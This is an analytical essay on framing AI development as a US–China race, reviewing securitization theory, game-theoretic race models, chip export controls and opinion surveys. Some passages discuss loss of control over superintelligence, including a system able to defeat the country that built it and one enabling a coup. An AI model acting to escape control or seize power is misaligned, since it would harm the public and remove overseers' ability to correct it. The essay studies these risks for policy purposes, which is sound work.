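Some commenters accepted only part of the critique. One agreed that Aschenbrenner was wrong to present his course as inevitable, since he had barely considered treating AI as a threat to humanity, but still thought he was more likely to be right about what to do. Another was moving towards Aschenbrenner's side because political opposition seemed to block anything better. Deogin replied that pessimism about a global effort was no reason to endorse one of the worst approaches. The second commenter then asked what the alternative was if neither a global effort nor a pause was likely.

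### Definitions and a sample of ten

Deogin wrote that if national securitization leads to macrosecuritization failure, it is "definitionally" dangerous. A reader objected that defining a word cannot prove a fact about the world. Sears's definition of failure includes an inadequate response to the danger, so anyone who calls a case a failure has already called the response inadequate.

Deogin conceded that the sentence was poorly written and the definition "quite slippery", and could imagine macrosecuritization failing while governments still took effective action, but kept the underlying claim. Whether national-security thinking causes failure is a historical question, which Sears had tried to answer with cases.

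This defence works only if researchers can identify which account of security was prevailing without knowing the outcome. Otherwise the argument is still circular, though less obviously. Every great power produces documents about national survival and speeches about the fate of humanity. A historian who already knows that the talks collapsed will find plenty of documents about national survival and may conclude that the national account prevailed.

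Even with careful measurement, ten cases couldn't isolate the effect of framing. Four of them concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so they are not ten independent trials. More importantly, the successes tended to require smaller sacrifices from the great powers. Companies found substitutes for the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons let the existing nuclear powers keep theirs. But nuclear prohibition would have required those powers to give up their most powerful weapons, and stopping global warming would have required them to replace most of their energy supply. Perhaps the size of the sacrifice determines the framing, with leaders speaking for humanity when it is small and for the nation when it is large.

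Other scholars explain some of the same failures differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, studied nuclear weapons and climate change and found that policy makers tend to "eternalize" such threats, or treat them as permanent, so they don't feel like emergencies. Lewis-Jones argues that nuclear weapons give states a stable sense of who they are, which makes them reluctant to disarm. Sears's cases don't rule out either explanation.

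### When national measures protect everyone

Sears divided framings by whether they protect a nation or humanity. Rival and shared-danger framings differ in what they identify as the threat. A government can combine these two distinctions in four ways, as these examples show.

| | The threat is a rival state | The threat is misuse or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a nation | Building superintelligence before China does | Screening DNA orders so that nobody can attack the country with a designed pathogen |
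| Protecting humanity | Claiming that the freedom of the whole world depends on an American victory | Agreeing on worldwide limits to the most dangerous AI research |

Sears focused mainly on the contrast between the top left and the bottom right. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also examine the top right, which makes them more hopeful about national security. Suppose the American government worries that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon. It could require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and it could tighten the screening of orders for dangerous DNA sequences. These measures would be meant to protect Americans, but they would also make people elsewhere safer, since a pathogen released in Ohio could reach Shanghai. Governments also share a motive for such measures, because they all want to keep private groups from acquiring the means of large-scale violence.

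A measure aimed at China can have the same effect. The US government might order AI companies to guard their model weights so that Chinese spies can't copy them. That would also make the weights harder for terrorists and criminals to steal. But if another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, criminals can download that one instead.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that national measures can also lead to international agreements. A state already has ministries, laws and inspectors, so it can act at home more easily than it can begin with a treaty. It can then negotiate over whatever it can't fix alone. DNA screening would probably require negotiation soon, because a buyer turned away by an American supplier could try one abroad. Their historical example is biological weapons, which states gave up for national reasons before negotiating the convention against them.

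They don't claim that protecting a nation always protects humanity. States that compete for military advantage are likely to build AI into their armed forces and to take less care. In an extreme case, a country might bomb a rival's data centres to stop it from completing a transformative system. They conclude that whether a government aims to protect its nation or humanity matters less than how it frames the threat and which protective measures it chooses.

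That conclusion is more useful to an advocate than Sears's broader one because it allows each proposal to be judged separately, but there is still little evidence for it. DNA screening and guarding model weights show that a national measure can help everyone, but not how often governments will choose such measures once they see AI as a national security issue. If officials who start with DNA screening usually go on to compete for supremacy, Sears's conclusion would be closer to the truth.

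### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt the common assumption among critics of national-security framing that a framing about humanity would be safer. Responding to Sears's 2020 article, they credit him with thinking about security more carefully than most people who study threats to human survival, but object that he kept the old logic of emergency and applied it to the whole planet.

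Hobson and Corry worry first about who gets to define humanity and its interests. People have often used the words "humanity" and "civilization" to justify violence against those they excluded from these categories. A powerful state or a small international elite could do something similar today by presenting its own interests as everyone's. Hobson and Corry call this "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

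They also worry that emergency measures would have no natural limit. An invasion is a visible threat that eventually ends, but the risk that someone somewhere might build a dangerous technology never goes away. A government that wanted to eliminate that risk would have to watch everyone all the time. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads to surveillance of the entire planet.

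These objections are theoretical, and Hobson and Corry don't show that a humanity framing has ever led to surveillance on that scale. Sears took the first objection seriously. In a 2020 conversation that Belfield quotes, Sears admitted that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference" and asked who defines humanity "and for what ends".

In 1946, Baruch offered to protect mankind through an international authority, but Soviet diplomats expected the United States and its allies to hold a majority on it and use it to interfere in the Soviet economy. If the United States proposed a global AI authority today, while American companies still led the field, China could suspect the same, even if the Americans spoke sincerely about human survival.

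## What a race is, and how hostility between the racers changes it

Such suspicion is hard to remove, because a government can see some of what its rival builds but not what the rival intends to do with it. This creates what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the British navy to illustrate the problem. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but that fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, British leaders correctly saw it as a weapon against them, but they often overlooked how threatening their own ships looked to Germany. Householders rarely have this problem, because they can protect themselves with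 measures such as window bars that don't threaten their neighbors.

The dilemma gets worse when leaders don't understand it. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally compared the NATO treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars have reason to fear, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. An official who thinks this way will treat a rival's alarm as proof of bad intentions. Jervis also described the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s were so alert to the dilemma that they treated Hitler as an insecure ruler with limited grievances. Washington can't use the theory to determine whether China is an insecure rival or an aggressive one.

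Two games help explain when rivals can escape the dilemma. In the stag hunt, several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. They would all rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he expects someone else to leave. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. Trust is enough to solve the stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, a player who trusts the other still gains by cheating.

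People can also misdescribe the game they are in. Jervis found a 1903 memo in which the British army considered building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The army compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither would build. Someone who asks only whether America or China will win the AI race similarly leaves out the possibility that neither country races.

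### Is it an arms race?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars in this field tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI, unlike a nuclear missile, is a general-purpose technology. A hospital, a bank and an army might all use the same language model. Many prefer the term "technology race", but scholars do accept that the wider competition could include an arms race in military AI.

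Calling the competition an "arms race" implies that fear of attack drives it. One work in the review cites the US–Soviet space race, in which prestige was an important motive. Companies also race for profit. Reassuring China about American intentions would do little to slow a race for prestige or profit.

### Enmity and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely, so a level of 0.8 leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

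A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

A team that takes slightly fewer precautions is more likely to win, but its AI is also more likely to cause a disaster if the team wins. Greater enmity makes winning more valuable without changing the extra risk, so more hostile teams give up more safety. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose a safety level of μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

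Surprisingly, knowing more makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with μ = 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | No team knows any team's capability | Both teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |

A leader that knows its rival is close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead. When each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a lead of 0.4 takes full precautions when enmity is 0.4, but only half of them when enmity is 0.8.

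This partly supports Anthropic and Aschenbrenner, who argue that a longer American lead would leave more time for safety. But if the campaign for a longer lead also doubled enmity, the lead would have to double to keep safety the same.

The result about information concerns knowledge of what rivals can do, not of whether they are keeping an agreement, so it doesn't support secrecy in general. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. They suggest reducing enmity through shared technology, joint projects and common aims. They also found that adding teams usually increases the danger.

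In their model, more safety always means less risk of disaster. In a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz summarizes, developers also choose when to deploy, so investment in safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging them to deploy less mature systems sooner. For example, a company with better monitoring tools might release a model it would otherwise have held back for another year, and its rival might hurry to catch up. Safety research can still be worthwhile, but its effect depends partly on whether developers use it to reduce risk or to save time.

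### An invented example

Suppose two equally capable states are developing superintelligence, and each must choose to be Careful or Fast. All the numbers in this example are invented. Let D be the chance of disaster, p a state's own chance of winning and e its enmity. Its average payoff is:

(1 − D) × [1 − e(1 − p)]

The first part is the chance of avoiding disaster. The second is the value of the outcome without a disaster, which falls as the rival's chance of winning rises. The table gives each state's payoff at low and high enmity.

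| | Both Careful | Fast against a Careful rival | Careful against a Fast rival | Both Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster (D) | 5% | 25% | 25% | 45% |
| Own chance of winning (p) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Payoff at e = 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Payoff at e = 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

At e = 0.2, a state does best by being Careful whatever its rival does. If the rival is Careful, it gets 0.86 instead of 0.74, and if the rival is Fast, it gets 0.62 instead of 0.50. At e = 0.8, Fast is better in both cases, so the two states race and get 0.33 each, although they would get 0.57 each if both were Careful. The better choice switches from Careful to Fast at e = 0.5. Above that point the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the technology is as dangerous as before.

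Now suppose both governments come to believe that racing is much more dangerous. They put the chance of disaster at 50 per cent if one state is Fast, 75 per cent if both are, and still 5 per cent if both are Careful.

| | Both Careful | Fast against a Careful rival | Careful against a Fast rival | Both Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff at e = 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Payoff at e = 1 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

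If both states are Careful, neither now gains by switching to Fast, even at maximum enmity. But above about e = 0.77, if both are already racing, neither has a reason to stop alone. This makes the game a stag hunt, so the outcome depends on trust and verification.

Enmity also determines how much a state needs to trust its rival. At e = 0.8, a state should be Careful if it thinks there is at least an 8 per cent chance that its rival will be too. At e = 1, that threshold rises to 75 per cent. An inspection system that is good enough for moderately hostile states could therefore fail between bitter enemies.

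A message about AI can change both enmity and the perceived danger. Suppose enmity starts at 0.4 and both governments hold the original, lower estimates of danger, so both are Careful. A speech that only raises enmity to 0.8 starts a race, while one that only raises the perceived danger gives both governments another reason to be Careful. But a speaker who says that superintelligence could kill everyone, and that China must therefore not build it first, may raise both.

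The outcome then depends on how much each number rises. At e = 0.4, mutual care is stable if the governments think one Fast state would create at least a 21 per cent chance of disaster, but at e = 0.8 that threshold rises to 38 per cent. In this example, a message that frightens people a little about AI and a lot about China would therefore start a race, even if the speaker wanted more safety.

### When disaster is worse than defeat

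*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, reaches similar conclusions with a different model. Two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. The model also allows the harm from losing control to exceed the benefit of a safe victory, which seems reasonable if losing control could mean extinction.

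The table shows how bad losing control must be before each kind of restraint becomes rational for two equally matched states. The figures come from the paper's formulas, and a figure of 1 means that losing control is as bad as a safe victory is good.

| Situation | A mutual pause is stable | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty about the technology | 1.6 | 8.9 |
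| Smaller advantage for the winner (0.7 instead of 1), low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The advantage of winning depends partly on how hostile the rivals are, so reducing hostility makes a pause easier to sustain. Uncertainty about the technology also helps, because a state is less willing to take large risks when it isn't sure that speed will bring victory. Telling a government that superintelligence is certain and that the winner will take everything therefore gives it two reasons to race.

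If one state is ahead, it may pause while the state behind races to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". This can happen because the leader has a good chance of winning safely, while its rival can win only by taking risks. Persuading only Washington that AI is dangerous wouldn't prevent it.

They argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, which would make a pause more realistic. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes, but much of it comes from the United States and Britain. Two of the authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

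### The argument that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. The first is Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed states. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

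One danger is the early attack that Deogin also feared, which China might carry out with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. The United States could avoid this risk only under three conditions, each of which creates a problem for the argument for racing:

- China might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no rival to race.
- The United States might keep its project secret, but its data centres and energy use would be hard to hide.
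- China might think it could win the race itself, but then the race would be close and leave no time for caution.

Spying makes the problem worse, because the United States loses its lead if China can steal the American system, and China has more reason to attack if it can't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

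Loss of control is also a greater danger under these assumptions. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the country that built it. AI would probably have to improve very quickly for one country to gain such an advantage before others caught up, and researchers would then have little time to develop new ways of controlling it.

Even a system that obeyed its operators could threaten American democracy. The few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would make a coup much easier. A race would probably also mean building the system in secret, with little public oversight.

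Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments are in a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each would rather hold back if it expected its rival to do the same. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too, so verification could be far from perfect and still give each state enough confidence to hold back.

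Their argument applies even to governments that put the nation before humanity. In their example, Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. A government concerned only with national survival would build its own. A reliable agreement could change that decision by lowering the chance that China builds one.

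### Is it really a stag hunt?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, compare the harm both states would suffer in a catastrophe with the extra benefit a state expects from speeding up while its rival doesn't. They show that if the benefit is larger, both states are in a prisoner's dilemma and will speed up. If the harm is larger, mutual restraint can be stable.

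This exposes a weakness in *The Manhattan Trap*. A decisive military advantage makes a race more dangerous, but it also makes winning more valuable and losing more frightening. In the invented example, it raises both D and e. Katzke and Futerman's argument requires the danger to rise by more than the incentive to race. They say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, but later conclude that it would be highly probable. A government that was confident it could control its own system and thought China unlikely to attack could accept both of their assumptions and still decide to race.

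The models also differ on how much one state can achieve alone. In the invented example, a state that stays Careful against a Fast rival cuts the chance of disaster from 45 to 25 per cent. Abraham and colleagues assume that the full loss from catastrophe applies as soon as either state speeds up. Caution by one state then does nothing to reduce that loss, so a state that expects its rival to race will always race too. Their assumption is probably too pessimistic if the careful state might still win, but it explains why they emphasise verification so much.

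Supporters of racing often doubt that verification could work. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes one who says compliance with any treaty would be "near-impossible to enforce". Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites could see, and that inspectors could distinguish it from most civilian AI. They concede that verification would become harder if developers learned to train such systems with much less computing power or across many sites.

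Their claim about civilian AI is less convincing. The companies trying to build superintelligence already sell their most capable models to businesses and the public. Inspectors could find a large data centre and still struggle to tell whether it was training a commercial product or something a treaty prohibited.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country as a single player that decides once. But a president has to think about the next election, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such pressures can conflict with a country's long-term interests. Companies also make their own decisions, whereas Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct them.

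Time can make cooperation easier. In another version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the two states choose repeatedly until one develops AGI. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings good returns in the meantime, both states have more reason to stay careful. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

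Governments also have more than two choices. They could continue developing AI while spending more on safety, or prepare for whatever happens. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the United States better able to withstand AI-enabled attacks, whoever is ahead. That could make losing less harmful and so reduce the pressure to race. States might also sabotage each other's projects, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats as a separate scenario.

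For framing, the most important assumption is that both governments judge the danger in the same way. Suppose enmity in the invented example is 0.7, and only the American government adopts the higher estimates of danger. The United States would be Careful, but China would still do better by being Fast. An American campaign about loss of control could therefore slow the United States without stopping the race, unless it also persuaded people in Beijing.

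The models also don't explain where hostility comes from, so they can't show whether the rival framing causes it or only results from it.

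## Whether the framing creates zero-sum thinking or reports it

Talk of an AI race between the United States and China might make the two governments more hostile, or it might only describe hostility that already existed. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) allowed for both in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They warned that race rhetoric could lead people to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely, but they also wrote that it "reflects real shifts in strategy", such as China's declared ambition to lead the world in AI. They treated the rhetoric and an actual race as separate dangers, since a government can act as if it is in a race when nobody else is racing.

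Ó hÉigeartaigh put the point more strongly in 2025, when he circulated the paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction". Transformer quotes his warning that a supposed race to decisive strategic advantage could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he argues that China's AI strategy serves long-term development while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. Someone could agree with that and still think the two countries are rivals in trade, military power and AI itself, so claims about the general rivalry and claims about a race to AGI need separate evidence.

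### How the China argument reached Washington

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American technology executives soon used the fear to seek government money and oppose restrictions. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of users. He told them that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

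People who feared AI itself made the argument too. Jason Matheny had studied risks to human survival at Oxford before he worked at the National Security Commission on AI. In its 2021 report, the commission called for a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the chip controls of October 2022 to a small group that included Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, the last two of whom became White House technology advisers. After ChatGPT appeared that November, senior Biden officials grew more worried about AGI. Many people in Washington came to believe that it was close, would arrive suddenly, and would let whoever built it first dominate for good.

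Transformer discloses that its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded work at two of the research organizations that shaped Biden's policy. The article criticizes ideas that its own funder helped to spread, which makes that criticism a little more believable.

President Trump's second administration kept the argument that the US must beat China but reversed much of Biden's policy. Under Biden, winning meant reaching AGI first while keeping the best chips away from China. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said winning meant that the world runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad. He also cited the race to defend repealing Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

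If the same framing can justify both withholding chips and selling them, it can't determine policy by itself. It may still affect which proposals policymakers consider. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer about an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

Her remark doesn't show how much persuading went on. Lobbyists choose arguments that their listeners already find convincing, so this one may have spread because officials in both parties were worried about China before anyone spoke to them about AI.

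### The rivalry that came first

Those officials had reasons to worry. By 2017 China's economy was nearly two-thirds the size of America's, and China had built military bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea. The first Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and restricted sales to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 2019. These disputes were about trade, spying and control of the western Pacific, and they would have arisen without modern AI.

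Even some critics of the race story accept that the US and China are competing. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin grants that "the competition with China is real" but questions whether there is a decisive race to AGI.

American opinion offers some support for the view that the rivalry came before the framing. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 people. Asked how concerned they would be if China led the world in AI, 38 per cent chose 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 72 per cent chose at least 6. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership mattered more, but they were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concludes that the worry comes from broader attitudes to China. That is plausible, but a single survey can't rule out other explanations, such as that years of headlines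 about a race may have worried people who know little about AI as much as those who know a lot.

The evidence for a Chinese race to AGI is weaker. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 refers only to exploring "development paths" for general AI. China's government has also made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would probably require. Private investment in AI is also smaller in China. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company whose chief executive does want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

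China's public plans are imperfect evidence, because a government that wanted superintelligence for military reasons might not announce it. Chinese companies could also reach AGI without the government telling them to. But an American official who assumes that Beijing is sprinting towards AGI is assuming much more than China's published plans support.

### Races against rivals who weren't racing

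Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2022 that the United States had twice raced against a rival that was hardly competing.

The first case is the Manhattan Project. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, so the physicists who urged Washington to build a bomb had good reason to fear that Hitler would get one. But German officials decided against a full-scale effort in 1942, around when the American project was starting, and the Americans didn't know. In November 1944, an intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The project continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because its original reason no longer applied. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test.

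By then the project had other purposes. The United States was still fighting Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The work began out of fear of a German bomb, but it no longer depended on that fear once the government had committed thousands of people and about $2 billion to it.

The second case is the missile gap. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American analysts predicted that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged them by boasting about his missile factories. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Satellite photographs then showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of such missiles and that the United States had more. The United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. Robert McNamara,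 who was defence secretary during the build-up, admitted in 1967 that with better information the country wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal.

Bad intelligence caused much of the trouble in both cases, as did Soviet bluffing in the second, so framing was not the only cause. But both cases show that framing a situation as a rivalry can start a large programme that nobody stops when the facts turn out to be different.

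A mistaken belief may also matter less in some races than in others. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the order in which countries got the atomic bomb mattered enormously during the Second World War, but that coming second or even fourth mattered much less in the Cold War. On that view, whether AI is really a race depends on how powerful a weapon it becomes and how close the United States and China are to an all-out struggle.

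Errors about a rival's progress could last longer with AI than with missiles, because AI progress is harder to measure. Satellites could count launch pads. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, observes that older arms races had simple measures, such as the number of battleships or bombs, but a technology race doesn't. Still, Chinese companies publish their models and anyone can test them, so China is plainly a competitor in AI, whereas Germany was not a real competitor for the atomic bomb in 1944. Americans could nonetheless be wrong about China's purpose.

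Americans may also be wrong about their country's position in the race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that Americans who thought China was more advanced in AI outnumbered those who thought the United States was by three to one, though many were unsure. In the same period, Trump was telling reporters that America led everyone.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2025

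Export controls on advanced chips are the best place to look for evidence that the US and China are escalating the race in response to each other, because both governments acted publicly on known dates.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Files a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December |
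| Mid-2023 | | Bars Micron, an American chipmaker, from key infrastructure; requires licences to export gallium and germanium, metals used in chips |
| October 2023 | Extends the controls to slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule | Requires licences to export graphite, three days later |
| May 2024 | | Sets up a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry |
| December 2024 | Restricts advanced memory chips and blacklists 140 more companies | Bans exports of gallium and germanium to the United States the next day |
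| April 2025 | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market | Restricts exports of several rare earths, mainly in reply to tariffs |
| July–August 2025 | Agrees to allow H20 sales again | Discourages companies from buying the H20 |
| September–October 2025 | Extends controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Announces sweeping controls on rare earths; both sides then suspend these measures |

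In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) describes part of this sequence as a feedback loop. The more the West presents AI as a contest with one winner, the more China feels compelled to speed up, and China's efforts then seem to confirm the West's fears. Werner points out that Beijing also hears what American lobbyists tell Washington, and might respond by trying to catch up at any cost or even by attacking Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

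The dates support the idea of a loop, at least for the trade measures. China's replies in October 2023 and December 2024 came too quickly to be a coincidence. The case is weaker for China's investment in chips. As Werner notes, the 2024 fund was the third of its kind. China set up the first two in 2014 and 2019, before the American controls on AI chips, so the controls probably accelerated an existing policy.

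It is also hard to say how much of the loop comes from framing. The Commerce Department justified the 2022 rule by China's use of advanced chips for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. That justification doesn't depend on a race to AGI, and the rule came out before ChatGPT. According to Transformer, some of the people behind the controls had overlapped at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that had objected that the story of an AI arms race "obscures more than it reveals". But zero-sum reasoning, in which any Chinese progress counts as an American loss, did play a part. Three weeks before the rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States should no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips and must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

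China responded mostly to Washington's actions. A Chinese company that can't buy the best Nvidia chips will look for others whether Washington's stated reason is human rights or supremacy. A case where Washington's actions were friendly but its language was hostile would help isolate the effect of the language.

In July 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that China would be getting only America's fourth-best chip and that the US aimed to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. The *Financial Times* reported in August that some senior Chinese officials had found his remarks insulting and that regulators had then discouraged companies from buying the chip. This is probably the clearest sign in the whole sequence of events that American rhetoric changed Chinese behaviour.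 But the officials also wanted to help Chinese chipmakers and said they feared hidden tracking devices in the H20, so they might have discouraged purchases anyway.

### What survey experiments have found

A survey experiment can test a message's effect directly by showing different messages to randomly chosen groups. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one on 2,000 Americans in 2018 and described it in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their 2019 GovAI report. Everyone read that an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. One group read nothing else, and each of the other groups also read a short news article.

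| Article | Message | Person quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalist | The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A National Security Council official |
| Arms-race risk | The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk |
| Common humanity | The race could increase that risk, and people should use AI for the good of all | Stephen Hawking |

Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

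Neither the nationalist article nor the one about common humanity had a measurable effect on either answer. The article about the risks of an arms race reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, though it is unclear from the chapter whether 27 per cent fewer people agreed or the average score fell by that much. With three articles and two questions, this was the only effect out of six possible ones, so it is suggestive at best, especially since a very similar warning from Hawking had no effect.

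Americans' support for competition had almost no relationship to their support for cooperation, with a correlation of −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. This suggests they did not see the choice as zero-sum, since people who did would tend to favour one and reject the other. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, the correlation was −0.12 among people who had read about the risks of an arms race, so even they saw only a slight conflict between the two.

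The experiment is weaker evidence about the rival framing than it seems. Even the group that read no article had just learned that the United States and China were starting an arms race, so Zhang and Dafoe measured only the added effect of a nationalist article on people who had already heard the rival framing. One short article may have little effect compared with years of speeches. Zhang and Dafoe also did not ask about safety rules for American companies.

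Among more recent surveys on the trade-off between safety and the race, the closest to a test of the rival framing comes from America's New Majority Project, a campaign group. It asked people the same question before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. Afterwards, 33 per cent wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, which the group calls "a 14% increase". The figure probably rose from 19 per cent, though it could have risen from 29. The survey appears to have had no comparison group, and people who hear a question twice with an alarming message in between can usually guess which answer the pollster expects. Even so, the shift suggests that the argument leads some people to favour speed, although two-thirds still didn't choose it.

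Other polls find that voters want rules even when the question mentions China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey in which a majority of voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it on those terms. TIME reported a similar result from an AI Policy Institute poll in 2024. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll for a coalition of creative organizations that found more support for guardrails than for the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. Some of these sponsors wanted regulation, and the wording of a forced choice affects the answers a good deal. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), pollsters tried to be fair by pairing most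 options with the strongest objection. The 1,007 likely voters they surveyed still preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation.

The preference also appears outside the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people judged hypothetical packages of AI rules with randomly varied features. On average, they favoured safety over innovation and international rules over national ones. Respondents in China also leaned towards safety, but that result was not statistically significant.

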